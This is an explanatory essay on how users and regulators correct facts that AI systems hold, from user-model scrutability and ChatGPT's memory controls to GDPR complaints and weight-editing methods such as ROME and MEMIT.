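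The researchers themselves repaired 86.6% of the corrupted facts, instead of feeding these answers back into the robot, and trained a new embedding on the result. The score for ranking correct facts above incorrect ones rose from 32.1% to 69.9%. In simulated cleaning tasks, where the robot had to adapt a plan to objects that had moved or changed, its success rate was 33.7% higher than with the corrupted facts.

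The repairs could achieve these gains if people made them, but a household is unlikely to make so many. The dataset contained more than 6,000 facts, so the researchers repaired over 1,500. A user would come across only the facts behind actions she asked about. She might also replace some true facts with false ones, whereas the researchers changed only facts they knew were wrong.

Correcting one fact might not change the robot's behaviour either. Unlike the van's planner, which dropped the detour once the driver retracted the accident, this robot has to learn a new embedding from all its facts, and its other facts about food and refrigerators could still lead it to look for the coffee there. Daruna and colleagues measured the combined effect of many repairs, so their results don't show how often a single correction would change the inference the user objected to.

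## What an assistant stores about its user: from Tutor3 to ChatGPT's memory

A program that adapts to its user can be wrong about what she eats, where she lives or how much she already knows. Users often miss the controls for correcting these errors, and those who find them may correct a copy of the fact and leave the original in place. Such facts should be easier to correct than a sensor reading or a rule about bacteria, because the user is usually the best judge of them.

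### Keeping the evidence

Kay's group stored its user models in a form it called accretion. The program keeps evidence about the user as it accumulates, records the source of each piece, and interprets the evidence to reach a conclusion about the user. It can then show the user the evidence it used and how it interpreted that evidence.

Suppose Mynews, Kay's imaginary newspaper, bases Jane's interest in animal films on three high ratings and two orders from an online shop. Jane bought the films for her nephew, so she removes the orders from the evidence, and Mynews recalculates her interest from the ratings. If Mynews had stored only a score of 9 out of 10, Jane would have had to guess a better number, and nobody could have told later why it had changed. Jane could also accept all the evidence but object to how Mynews interprets it, for instance because an order shouldn't count as much as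 a rating.

### A link at the bottom of the page

Tutor3, the teaching software from Kay's group, had a much simpler user model. It stored a student's answers to a page of questions, such as whether she wanted to learn the material or revise it, and inferred nothing else about her. Course authors marked passages of each lesson with the answers that would make them appear, and the software left them out for other students.

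The group tried the first version, Tutor, on 113 students. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 29% explored how the software adapted to them. Of these, 27%, or about 9 students, checked what it had included and where it had left something out. The trial also exposed two design faults. Tutor showed where it had left out a passage but not the passage itself, and some students didn't realise they could change their answers later. A test of the second version found that users still couldn't examine the adaptation properly, so the group redesigned the explanation.

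In Tutor3, every adapted page had a link at the bottom labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" The link opened a list of the answers that had affected the page. From there, the student could open a copy of the lesson with the inserted passages in green and the excluded ones in red.

Five people tested this on an introductory computing course, playing a fictitious student named Fred who wanted to learn the material but had no interest in its history. All five understood that Fred's answers controlled what the lesson contained. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, one found it unaided, and a browser fault opened the explanation automatically for the fifth.

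One of the three managed for a while without the explanation by changing an answer, returning to the lesson and looking for differences. This revealed the inserted text but not the excluded text. The question page stated that students could change their answers at any time, but one participant finished the page believing that Fred had no influence over the adaptation, and another thought he might have some but didn't know how.

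Five people are too few to estimate how many users would miss such a link. But Tutor3 was close to the easiest possible case, because its whole user model fitted on one page and the user had written it herself. The paper concludes that scrutability is quite difficult to support. It recommends a short tutorial but concedes that this will help only if students do it.

### From saved notes to a summary

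ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, writes most of its user model itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from 4 June 2026, describes how this memory developed.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. A user could ask ChatGPT to remember that she was travelling to Singapore in July, and it would add a note and use it in later chats. The note didn't update by itself, so it still listed the trip as upcoming after she had come home.

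In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and selects what may be useful later. At first it only supplemented the list, but the June 2026 version can work without it. This version also keeps revising what it has stored. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The user sees a prose summary under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

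The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports scores from OpenAI's own tests. The score for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. The score for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

OpenAI's recall test used questions that ChatGPT could answer well only if it knew a fact about the user, such as which camera they owned. The preference test included checking whether a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas got vegetarian ones. The third test used questions whose right answers depended on how much time had passed. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of questions or describe the grading in detail. None of the three tests involved a user correcting a memory, so the scores don't show whether a correction lasts.

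### What the user can see

The memory summary gives a general description of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, and she can also ask the chatbot directly. OpenAI introduced a second feature, Sources, on 5 May (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). It appears below individual answers and lists the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped personalise the answer, along with any custom instructions (the user's written directions for every chat). Sources is better for finding a fault because the user starts from an answer that looks wrong, as the van's driver started from a route.

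Neither view is complete. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The Sources view may not list everything that shaped an answer. A user may therefore read the whole summary and find no mistake even though ChatGPT is using a false belief about her.

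### What each control changes

The same help page describes several ways to change or avoid what ChatGPT has stored. The controls vary by plan, region and device.

| Control | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the summary by typing a correction or highlighting text | The remembered information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| "Don't mention this again" | How often ChatGPT refers to the information | The original source |
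| Delete a saved memory | That entry | Mentions of it in past chats |
| Delete a chat | That chat | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Disconnect an app, such as an email account | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that used its content |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary, and whether memory is on | Past chats |
| Temporary chat | Nothing in memory | Everything |

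A temporary chat is the closest thing to a one-off override. By default, it neither uses nor adds to what ChatGPT has stored about the user. A user who wants restaurant ideas for somebody with different tastes can get them without editing her own preferences. Since August 2026, she has been able to let a temporary chat use her memories, but she must choose this at the start. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may use it to personalise later answers.

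Users can also limit where a memory applies. In a project (a set of related chats) with project-only memory, ChatGPT can draw on other chats in the same project but not on anything outside it, and chats outside the project can't draw on those inside. Someone writing a first-person novel could use this to keep details about the narrator, such as a divorce, out of her own profile.

### Suppressing a fact and removing it

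"Don't mention this again" suits a fact that is true but unwelcome. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes "don't bring up Stan again". If Stan is her former partner, it is still true that she lived with him, so she has nothing to retract. Her instruction doesn't change the fact but adds a rule about using it. The rule also applies to later conversations, unlike a one-off override.

Suppression is the wrong remedy for a false fact. Suppose ChatGPT has wrongly stored that a user is vegetarian. If she suppresses the subject, ChatGPT may stop writing "since you're vegetarian" but still suggest only vegetarian restaurants. OpenAI promises only that the option reduces references to the information, and doesn't explain on its help page whether the information can still affect an answer that never mentions it.

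A chatbot's memory can affect its behaviour even when the chatbot doesn't mention what it remembers. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or a character. In one participant's role-play, the character put the user's hand into his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene without referring to that scene. The participant liked this continuity less when it came at the wrong time, complaining that the character "cannot tell which memories fit which moment". In another role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a fear of thunder that it had stored. The fear may have been real, so deleting it from memory would not have solved the problem.

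Some users want a fact to disappear only for a while. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, several participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that they wouldn't have to revisit it, while one stressed the importance of keeping everything. Another suggested blocking certain memories temporarily and reactivating them later, because people's feelings about the past change. If the memories were deleted instead, the user would have to enter everything again to restore them.

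### Why a deleted memory can return

Suppose the user's profile calls her vegetarian because she once asked ChatGPT for vegetarian restaurants for a visiting friend. If she deletes that line from the summary, she removes only the system's conclusion. The chat about restaurants remains, and the background process could draw the same conclusion from it again, as the navigation device would from its flood report.

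This is an inference from OpenAI's description of the system, but the company's instructions support it. To remove a saved memory, OpenAI tells users to delete both the entry and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. It also warns that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

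Removing every source can be a lot of work, and it may delete things the user wants to keep. In the vegetarian example, the chat contains a useful list of restaurants and nothing false. She would do better to add a correction, such as "I'm not vegetarian; I was asking for a friend", which gives the system a reason to interpret the old chat differently. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system weighs a correction against older chats, so she would have to check later answers to see whether it worked.

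A correction also suits an outdated fact. If she has moved from Leeds to Bristol, her old chats about Leeds were right when she wrote them, and ChatGPT may need them to answer a question about where she used to live. Deletion makes most sense when she doesn't want the system to hold the information, whether or not it is true.

Two research systems use provenance to make such changes easier. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) presents DeLLM, a memory design that uses a graph of where information came from when it deletes something. *PACMI* (2026) uses provenance to invalidate memories that depend on an outdated one, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system followed its recorded reasons. In PACMI's test, an answer fails if it presents an outdated memory as current, but it may use that memory as evidence of how things used to be.

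OpenAI may keep logs of saved memories for up to 30 days after a user deletes them, for safety and debugging. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", a setting available on some accounts, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that off. Deleting a memory wouldn't undo what a model had already learned from it.

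### Exact entries or a rewritten summary

Some users thought the change of June 2026 took control away from them. On OpenAI's user forum, Deltarune objected in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that a generated summary can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries the user has chosen. Others in the thread agreed. One had used saved memories to store working rules, such as patching a draft instead of rewriting it. If an entry was wrong or stale, this user could find and fix it. With the summary, the user found it harder to tell what ChatGPT knew from what it was inferring.

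Another participant called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard". The summary might reduce detailed entries about medication, follow-up dates and safety to a line about a user who has insomnia and takes something for it. The user would find nothing false to correct in that line, even though it omits the details that mattered.

Someone signing as "Mark G." passed the complaints on for review and replied that OpenAI didn't intend the summary to replace saved memories. But OpenAI calls the older system "legacy" in its release notes. Where the option exists, users have to choose between that system and the new one in the settings, so the complaint was reasonable. The thread doesn't show how many people share it, since satisfied users had little reason to post.

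OpenAI objects that the list of saved memories depended on users to maintain it. The technology news site Thurrott quotes the company as saying that saved memories often became stale and could contradict one another, as when a user has the entries "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

Those two entries don't strictly contradict each other, because a runner with a sprained ankle may still plan to run the race. If the system removed the marathon, the summary would be wrong again once the ankle healed. But OpenAI is right that an assistant shouldn't recommend a long run that afternoon, and few people would think to edit a list after spraining an ankle.

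Whether the system should revise an entry automatically probably depends on the entry. Automatic revision helps with a trip or an injury, because these change without the user reporting it. A dosage or a working rule should stay exactly as the user wrote it until she changes it. One user in the thread asked for a way to pin such entries so that the system couldn't rewrite them. Custom instructions partly serve this purpose, and in July 2026 OpenAI raised their limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters.

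### Claude, Gemini and plain-text instructions

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also carry information from one conversation to another. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited commercial assistants and measured how often they still disclosed personal information after complete deletion.

| Assistant | Disclosure rate in one condition | Average over four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% |
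| Gemini | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Deletion reduced disclosure but didn't fully prevent it in any assistant. Gemini disclosed no deleted information in one condition, but its disclosure rate reached 7.9% in the others. With a second method of giving the assistants information, the rate was 18.1% for the companion app Replika and 2.2% for Microsoft's Copilot. In that part of the audit, ChatGPT mainly disclosed information about the user's sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household.

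The audit suggests that deletion worked much better in Claude and Gemini than in ChatGPT. Those two assistants may not be easier to correct, however, because a user who changes "vegetarian" to "eats everything" needs the assistant to use the new fact as well as forget the old one. The timing of such a test could also affect its results, because OpenAI warns that deletions can take a while to spread through its systems.

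Coding agents, which write and test software, often take standing instructions from a plain text file in the project's folder. OpenAI's agent Codex uses one called AGENTS.md, and since June 2026 its app has had a command that generates a first draft. The file might tell the agent which command runs the tests or which folder to leave alone. A programmer can read every line, change one word and know that the rest is unchanged. If the project is under version control, the team can also see who changed a line and when.

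This is close to what the forum users wanted, but it has the weakness that OpenAI saw in saved memories. If the team changes its test command and nobody edits the file, the agent will keep using the old one. A change to the file also affects everyone on the project, so a programmer who wants shorter explanations just for herself shouldn't put that preference there. And the agent may not follow an instruction even if users can read it.

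### Facts that go out of date without anyone saying so

Users rarely tell an assistant that a fact it has stored is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer this from what users say later. In its main example, a user tells an assistant that she cycles to work every day. Months later, she mentions that she broke her leg the day before. She never says that she has stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan her commute by bicycle.

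They call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. The first is

m ⊨ₖ ¬v

which means that the new message m, together with general knowledge K, implies that the old belief v no longer holds. The second is that no message after the original one explicitly cancels the belief. Some conflicts concern a single attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others pass from one attribute to another, as the broken leg affects the commute. This second kind requires propagation, and nobody has recorded the links for the system to follow.

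Language models drafted the 400 scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers hid the two relevant conversations among many unrelated ones. They then asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, these would be:

- A direct question asks whether she still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a maintenance plan, since she rides every day.
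- A practical request asks for a commuting plan for this week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table combines the results for the two kinds of conflict.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
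| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Questions with a false premise were hardest for every system except CUPMem. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact still held, but it usually accepted the same fact when the user took it for granted. This matters for correction because a user may repeat an outdated fact out of habit or ask a question that assumes it. Conflicts that passed from one attribute to another were also harder, with Gemini's score on direct questions falling from 92% to 69%.

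LightMem is a separate memory program that stores and retrieves notes for a language model. According to its records, when new information arrived, it found the corresponding old note among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those old notes for updating, so nearly all of them stayed in the store alongside the new ones. For questions with a false premise, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

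Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMem, which settles such conflicts when it stores new information. It finds old entries that the new information might affect, including entries about other subjects, and keeps each one, marks it as stale, replaces it or marks the current value as unknown. The last option would have helped with the van that briefly had no recorded weight, because a planner could treat "unknown" as a reason to ask. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It helped much less with practical requests, where the score was only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

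The same people designed the benchmark and CUPMem, although they fixed CUPMem's categories before the evaluation and separately from the benchmark's. Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot, and the expected answer is that she has moved. She might be on a long visit, so asking her would be safer than changing her address.

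The test covers models and memory programs, so its scores don't apply directly to ChatGPT's memory or Gemini's app, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The results are still a reason for caution about OpenAI's 75.1% for staying accurate, because that score came from questions about the passage of time, and knowing that July is over is easier than working out what a broken leg changes.

Older benchmarks revealed less about this problem. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), one widely used test, LongMemEval, spreads an update over at most two sessions, and another, PersonaMem, over at most three. A person who uses an assistant for years may update the same fact many times.

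### Asking an assistant to forget

Instead of searching through menus, a user can tell the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether this works. The request arrives as an ordinary message, and the memory system has to interpret it and remove the information without further help.

Several of the systems had no way to remove what they had stored. One of them, A-MEM, could still rewrite its notes, so in the terms of the van's planner, it could assert a new value over an old one but couldn't retract anything. When users asked it to replace a fact, for example by writing "I live in Bristol now", it almost always did, but it kept most of the facts they asked it to delete with requests like "forget where I live".

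Some assistants have no separate store and reread the whole conversation before each answer. When a user asks one to forget a fact, the request is added to the conversation as another instruction, and the fact stays in the earlier text. This suppresses the fact rather than deleting it, even if the assistant replies that it has forgotten.

*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) goes further by changing what the model computes from a conversation. To produce a reply, a language model converts the text into lists of numbers and stores them. The researchers modified Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to keep track of which lists came from which exchange. When a user deleted an exchange, the model could leave those lists out. It disclosed fewer deleted answers this way than when the researchers only told it to forget, but an attacker could still detect that some deleted records had once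 existed.

Lasting memory also lets falsehoods last if somebody manages to plant them.

### Who uses the controls

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's saved memories using records that 80 users had requested under European data protection law and donated for research. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, such as to remember or forget something, and only 25 people had made any such request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, with 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates coming from a direct command.

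These figures show that most users had not chosen most of what ChatGPT stored. That isn't evidence of a malfunction, because ChatGPT's policy allows it to save useful details without a request. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. The other 16% would be about 330 entries, or five for each person who had any. These may still be true, but a user would have good reason to check them.

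About 7% of the entries fell into the sensitive categories that the law protects most strictly, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the entries, and its labels matched those of human judges only 74% of the time.

The study searched conversations for requests, so it can't show how many people opened the list in their settings. Someone who deleted entries there without making a request in a conversation would be counted as never having intervened. The 31% who made a request are close to the 29% of students who explored Tutor's adaptation, but asking a chatbot to remember a birthday takes less curiosity than checking how a lesson was adapted.

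*What should AI forget?* (2026) studies ways for users to specify what an assistant shouldn't save. Participants rate how much mental effort this takes and say whether they understood why the system had or hadn't saved something. Too many requests for permission could also put people off. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of people who use ChatGPT's health feature already let it use their connected data without asking each time.

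In September 2026, OpenAI began introducing a Privacy Center that gathers links to the memory settings in one place. This should help people who already want to change something. Sources may reach more of those who don't, because it appears with an answer that could prompt them to look. But they still have to tap a small icon below the answer, much as Tutor3's students had to notice a link at the bottom of the page.

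## Facts held in a neural network's weights: a legal complaint and model editing

ChatGPT users can delete a saved memory because the program stores it as a separate entry. The underlying language model also makes statements about people based on what it learned in training, which isn't stored in separate entries that users can delete. In 2024 and 2025, two people asked European regulators to make OpenAI correct false statements of this kind.

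### A birthday and a murder

In April 2024, the Vienna privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name him, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was the person concerned. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but that would also have blocked all other information about him. OpenAI did not disclose which data had led to the false date or where the data came from. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company as arguing that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

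Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had a worse experience when he asked ChatGPT who he was, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him in Norway. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had been sentenced to 21 years. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly stated that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the two sons was close to the real one. When he complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

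In his complaint, Holmen asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it gives accurate results about him. He also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggests a fine.

Neither man's complaint has been decided. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the Schrems case, records that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024. OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 it had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of cases, still showed it as pending in late October 2026. The Irish commission now leads on Holmen's complaint as well. In late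 November 2026, noyb listed it as pending too, with no new entry since June 2025.

By the time Holmen complained to the regulator, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer. But noyb objected that the false information remained in the system, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*.

That description may not be quite right. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model that hallucinates makes up a false statement rather than repeating an error in its training data. Probably no document ever accused Holmen of murder, so the model may never have held an accusation that anyone could retract. It may have learned almost nothing about him and completed his name with the kind of story that often follows a Norwegian name and the word "who". If so, his case resembles the missing bridge more than the outdated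 flood report, and the model would need either to learn true facts about him or to say more often that it doesn't know.

### Rectification and oversight

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify, without delay, data that is inaccurate "having regard to the purposes" for which they use it. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified and incomplete data completed. In the terms used for the van's planner, the law covers retracting a fact, replacing it and asserting a missing one. It applies whether the stored fact is outdated or was never true.

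The reference to purposes leaves room for argument. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it uses personal information to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next likely word. If that is the purpose, a false sentence that sounds likely might be accurate enough. The regulators answered in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) that the accuracy required depends on what people use ChatGPT for, and OpenAI allows many uses. An error in a wedding speech matters less than one in the assessment of a job application. Canadian law is worded differently, but the same reasoning would fit the GDPR.

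Jansen raises the prior question of whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data at all. In Jansen's view, this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, so an obvious fairy tale about Holmen might fall outside the law. But the answer Holmen received included a date, a place and a prison sentence, and read like a news report.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop it. This is a right to override individual outputs, which is different from rectification. The Allegheny hotline worker who investigates a family despite a low score is overriding the system, whereas replacing the wrong zero in the family's history would be rectification. Article 14 also covers only the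 system's overseers, so it gives nothing to a person in Holmen's position, who is the subject of an answer, and a general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The GDPR's duty of accuracy has applied since 2018.

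### Why there is no entry to look up

A language model computes each next word using billions of weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the words in the training text more probable. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that each adjustment depends on all the previous ones, so the influence of one document spreads across the weights and mixes with everything else. The company keeps no record of which text changed which weights, so it can't look up where a date of birth is stored or trace where it came from. The truth maintenance systems, by contrast, recorded the provenance of their facts as they ran.

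The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators describe what OpenAI does when somebody asks for a correction. OpenAI first verifies that the information concerns the person asking, then checks whether the model produces it. If the statement is wrong, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it puts the person's details, such as their name, on a blocklist. Filters check what users type and what ChatGPT answers against the blocklist, and stop any exchange that matches.

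OpenAI gives neither remedy to people it can't tell apart from others with the same name. The regulators asked how often this happens and received no figures. They accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only option, but found that OpenAI had failed to let people correct their information for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two older models the regulators examined.

OpenAI has since added two measures. After someone asks for a correction, it can make the model more likely to search the web when users ask about that person. For public figures, it can now also block a single detail without blocking the rest. This seems close to what Schrems wanted in 2024, except that ChatGPT would omit his date of birth instead of giving the right one. In May 2026, the federal commissioner accepted that these measures, together with better filtering of training data, give people an adequate way to correct the models'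 output about them.

The regulators' report doesn't describe OpenAI changing one fact in a model's weights directly. Researchers have been trying to do that for several years.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by asking which part of a model recalls a fact. They worked mostly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and with statements such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle."

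A model of this kind represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part (an MLP), which works on one word at a time. To see which of these matter for a fact, the researchers ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they gave it "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the intermediate numbers. The model predicted "Seattle".
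2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", and the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean numbers for one word at one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, those numbers had carried the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the numbers for the last word of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers (up to 6.6 points), and little came from attention at that word (1.6 points).

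Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers recall a subject's properties as the model finishes processing the subject's name. But this result is an average over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues (2023), later found that this kind of tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. An edit can succeed at a layer where the tracing found little.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

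Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second half of a feed-forward part, a matrix W, as a store of keys and values. A key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject. Multiplying it by W gives a value v, another list of numbers, which represents what the model retrieves about that subject. So Wk ≈ v for every subject stored in the layer.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes its key, k\*. It averages the layer's numbers for the name over a set of short random texts that end with it, so that the key doesn't depend on one sentence. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally it replaces W by

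Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the target value and the layer's current output. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer already uses. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that few other keys use. The change is called rank-one because the matrix ROME adds is a single column multiplied by a single row.

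For example, suppose a very small store has keys of two numbers and values of one number, positive for Paris and negative for Seattle. The layer already stores four Seattle landmarks with the key (1, 0) and one Paris landmark with the key (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W is (−2, 1). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so the layer returns −2 + 1 = −1, which means Seattle. We want it to return 4, which means Paris.

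The gap is 5. C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 1.25, so Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4. ROME adds 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4) to W, which becomes (−1, 5). Later, somebody uses the same formula to change the model's location for the Smith Tower, whose key is (1, −1), to Paris as well.

| Landmark | Key | Original | After moving the Space Needle | After moving the Smith Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
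| Space Needle | (1, 1) | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Four others in Seattle | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| One in Paris | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Smith Tower | (1, −1) | −3 | −6 | 4 |

The first edit moves the Space Needle to Paris as intended, and the five landmarks counted in C keep their cities. If the formula had left out C, it would have added 2.5 to both numbers and moved the four Seattle landmarks to Paris as well. The second edit also achieves its aim, but it sends the Space Needle back to Seattle and puts the other five in the wrong city. The formula does nothing to preserve earlier edits. The keys in this example have only two numbers, while a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400, so a real model can take many more edits before this happens.

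Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, on 10,000 facts, making one edit at a time. The model gave the wanted answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so the stronger evidence for ROME comes from a harder test with false statements. They report that ROME's edits in that test carried over to other wordings without affecting other subjects, while competing methods did only one or the other.

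ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object. "Schrems, date of birth, the right date" fits that form. Holmen's problem doesn't fit it well, because "Who is he?" has no single answer to write in, and blocking one invented crime wouldn't stop the model from producing another. An edited association also works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still not mention it when asked about Paris landmarks.

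MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) by Meng and other members of the same group, can make thousands of edits at once. It collects the new keys in a matrix K and the gaps between wanted and present values in a matrix R, and adds

R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The term K Kᵀ makes the method account for all the new facts together with the old ones. The method computes the best overall compromise instead of forcing each new value to be exact, and it spreads the change over several layers so that none has to change much. The group inserted up to 10,000 facts into models with 6 and 20 billion weights. Inserting many facts together helps if all the edits are known in advance, but requests for correction arrive one at a time, so a provider would still have to edit a model it has already edited.

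### Consequences that don't follow

Correcting Schrems's year of birth in a model should also change its answers about his age and whether he was old enough to vote in a given election. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, by Cohen and colleagues (2023), tests for such changes with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. In its main example, an editor adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son. The model should then also identify Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. The benchmark's questions cover both these consequences and facts that should stay the same, such as who Johnny Depp's other children are.

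The editing methods often failed to apply the change fully. Leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt was much simpler and scored best.

*MQuAKE*, by Zhong and colleagues (2023), tests edited models on questions that require combining several facts. For example, after an edit changes who the British prime minister is, one question might be whom the prime minister is married to. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the model recalled about 97% of the edited facts when asked directly, but answered only about 8% of the questions that depended on them. Before any editing, it had answered about 43% of the same questions in line with the original facts.

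This is propagation, which Doyle's program performed by following recorded reasons. A model has no recorded links from a birth date to an age. If it works out the age from the birth date when asked, an edit to the date can change the age too, but not if it learned the age separately from other sentences. A user has to ask the model for the age to find out whether the edit changed it.

### Damage from many edits, and a misleading test

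The effect on the landmarks in the table also occurs in practice. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta and colleagues repeatedly applied ROME and MEMIT to the same model. The model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability, then broke down abruptly. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), from the same group, traced some of ROME's sudden failures to an inconsistency in how the published program computed its keys. Correcting the inconsistency removed those failures but not the gradual loss.

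Single edits scored much lower when *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang and colleagues (2025), tested editing methods on ordinary question-answering data and let the models write their answers freely. Success averaged 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

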